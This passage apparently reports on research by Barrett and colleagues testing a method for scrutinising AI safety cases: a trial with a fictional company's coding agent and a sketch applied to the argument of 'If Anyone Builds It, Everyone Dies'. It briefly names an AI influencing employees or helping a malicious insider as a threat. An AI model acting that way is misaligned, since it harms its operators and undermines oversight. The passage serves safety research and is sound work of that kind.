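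The team then compared its own safety case with guidance on employees who betray their employers, and found that the case left out the possibility that an AI might influence employees or help a malicious one. Because the guidance came from a different field, it could reveal an omission that AI researchers in general might make.

The trial can't show that the method makes real decisions safer. The company was fictional, the team had little evidence about its proposed safeguards, and nobody tested whether decision-makers understood the result. Barrett and colleagues also sketched how they would apply the method to the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because that argument concerns systems that don't exist yet, they had to rely more on theories and indirect evidence. The method helped them find weakly supported steps in the argument, but people can still disagree about whether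 the theories are relevant.

In the trial, the team could not make a convincing case for using the coding agent as first planned, so it added more safeguards. Its most useful change was to decide whether to invest in developing and testing those safeguards, instead of whether to deploy the agent. The company could justify that smaller step without first settling whether the agent was safe.
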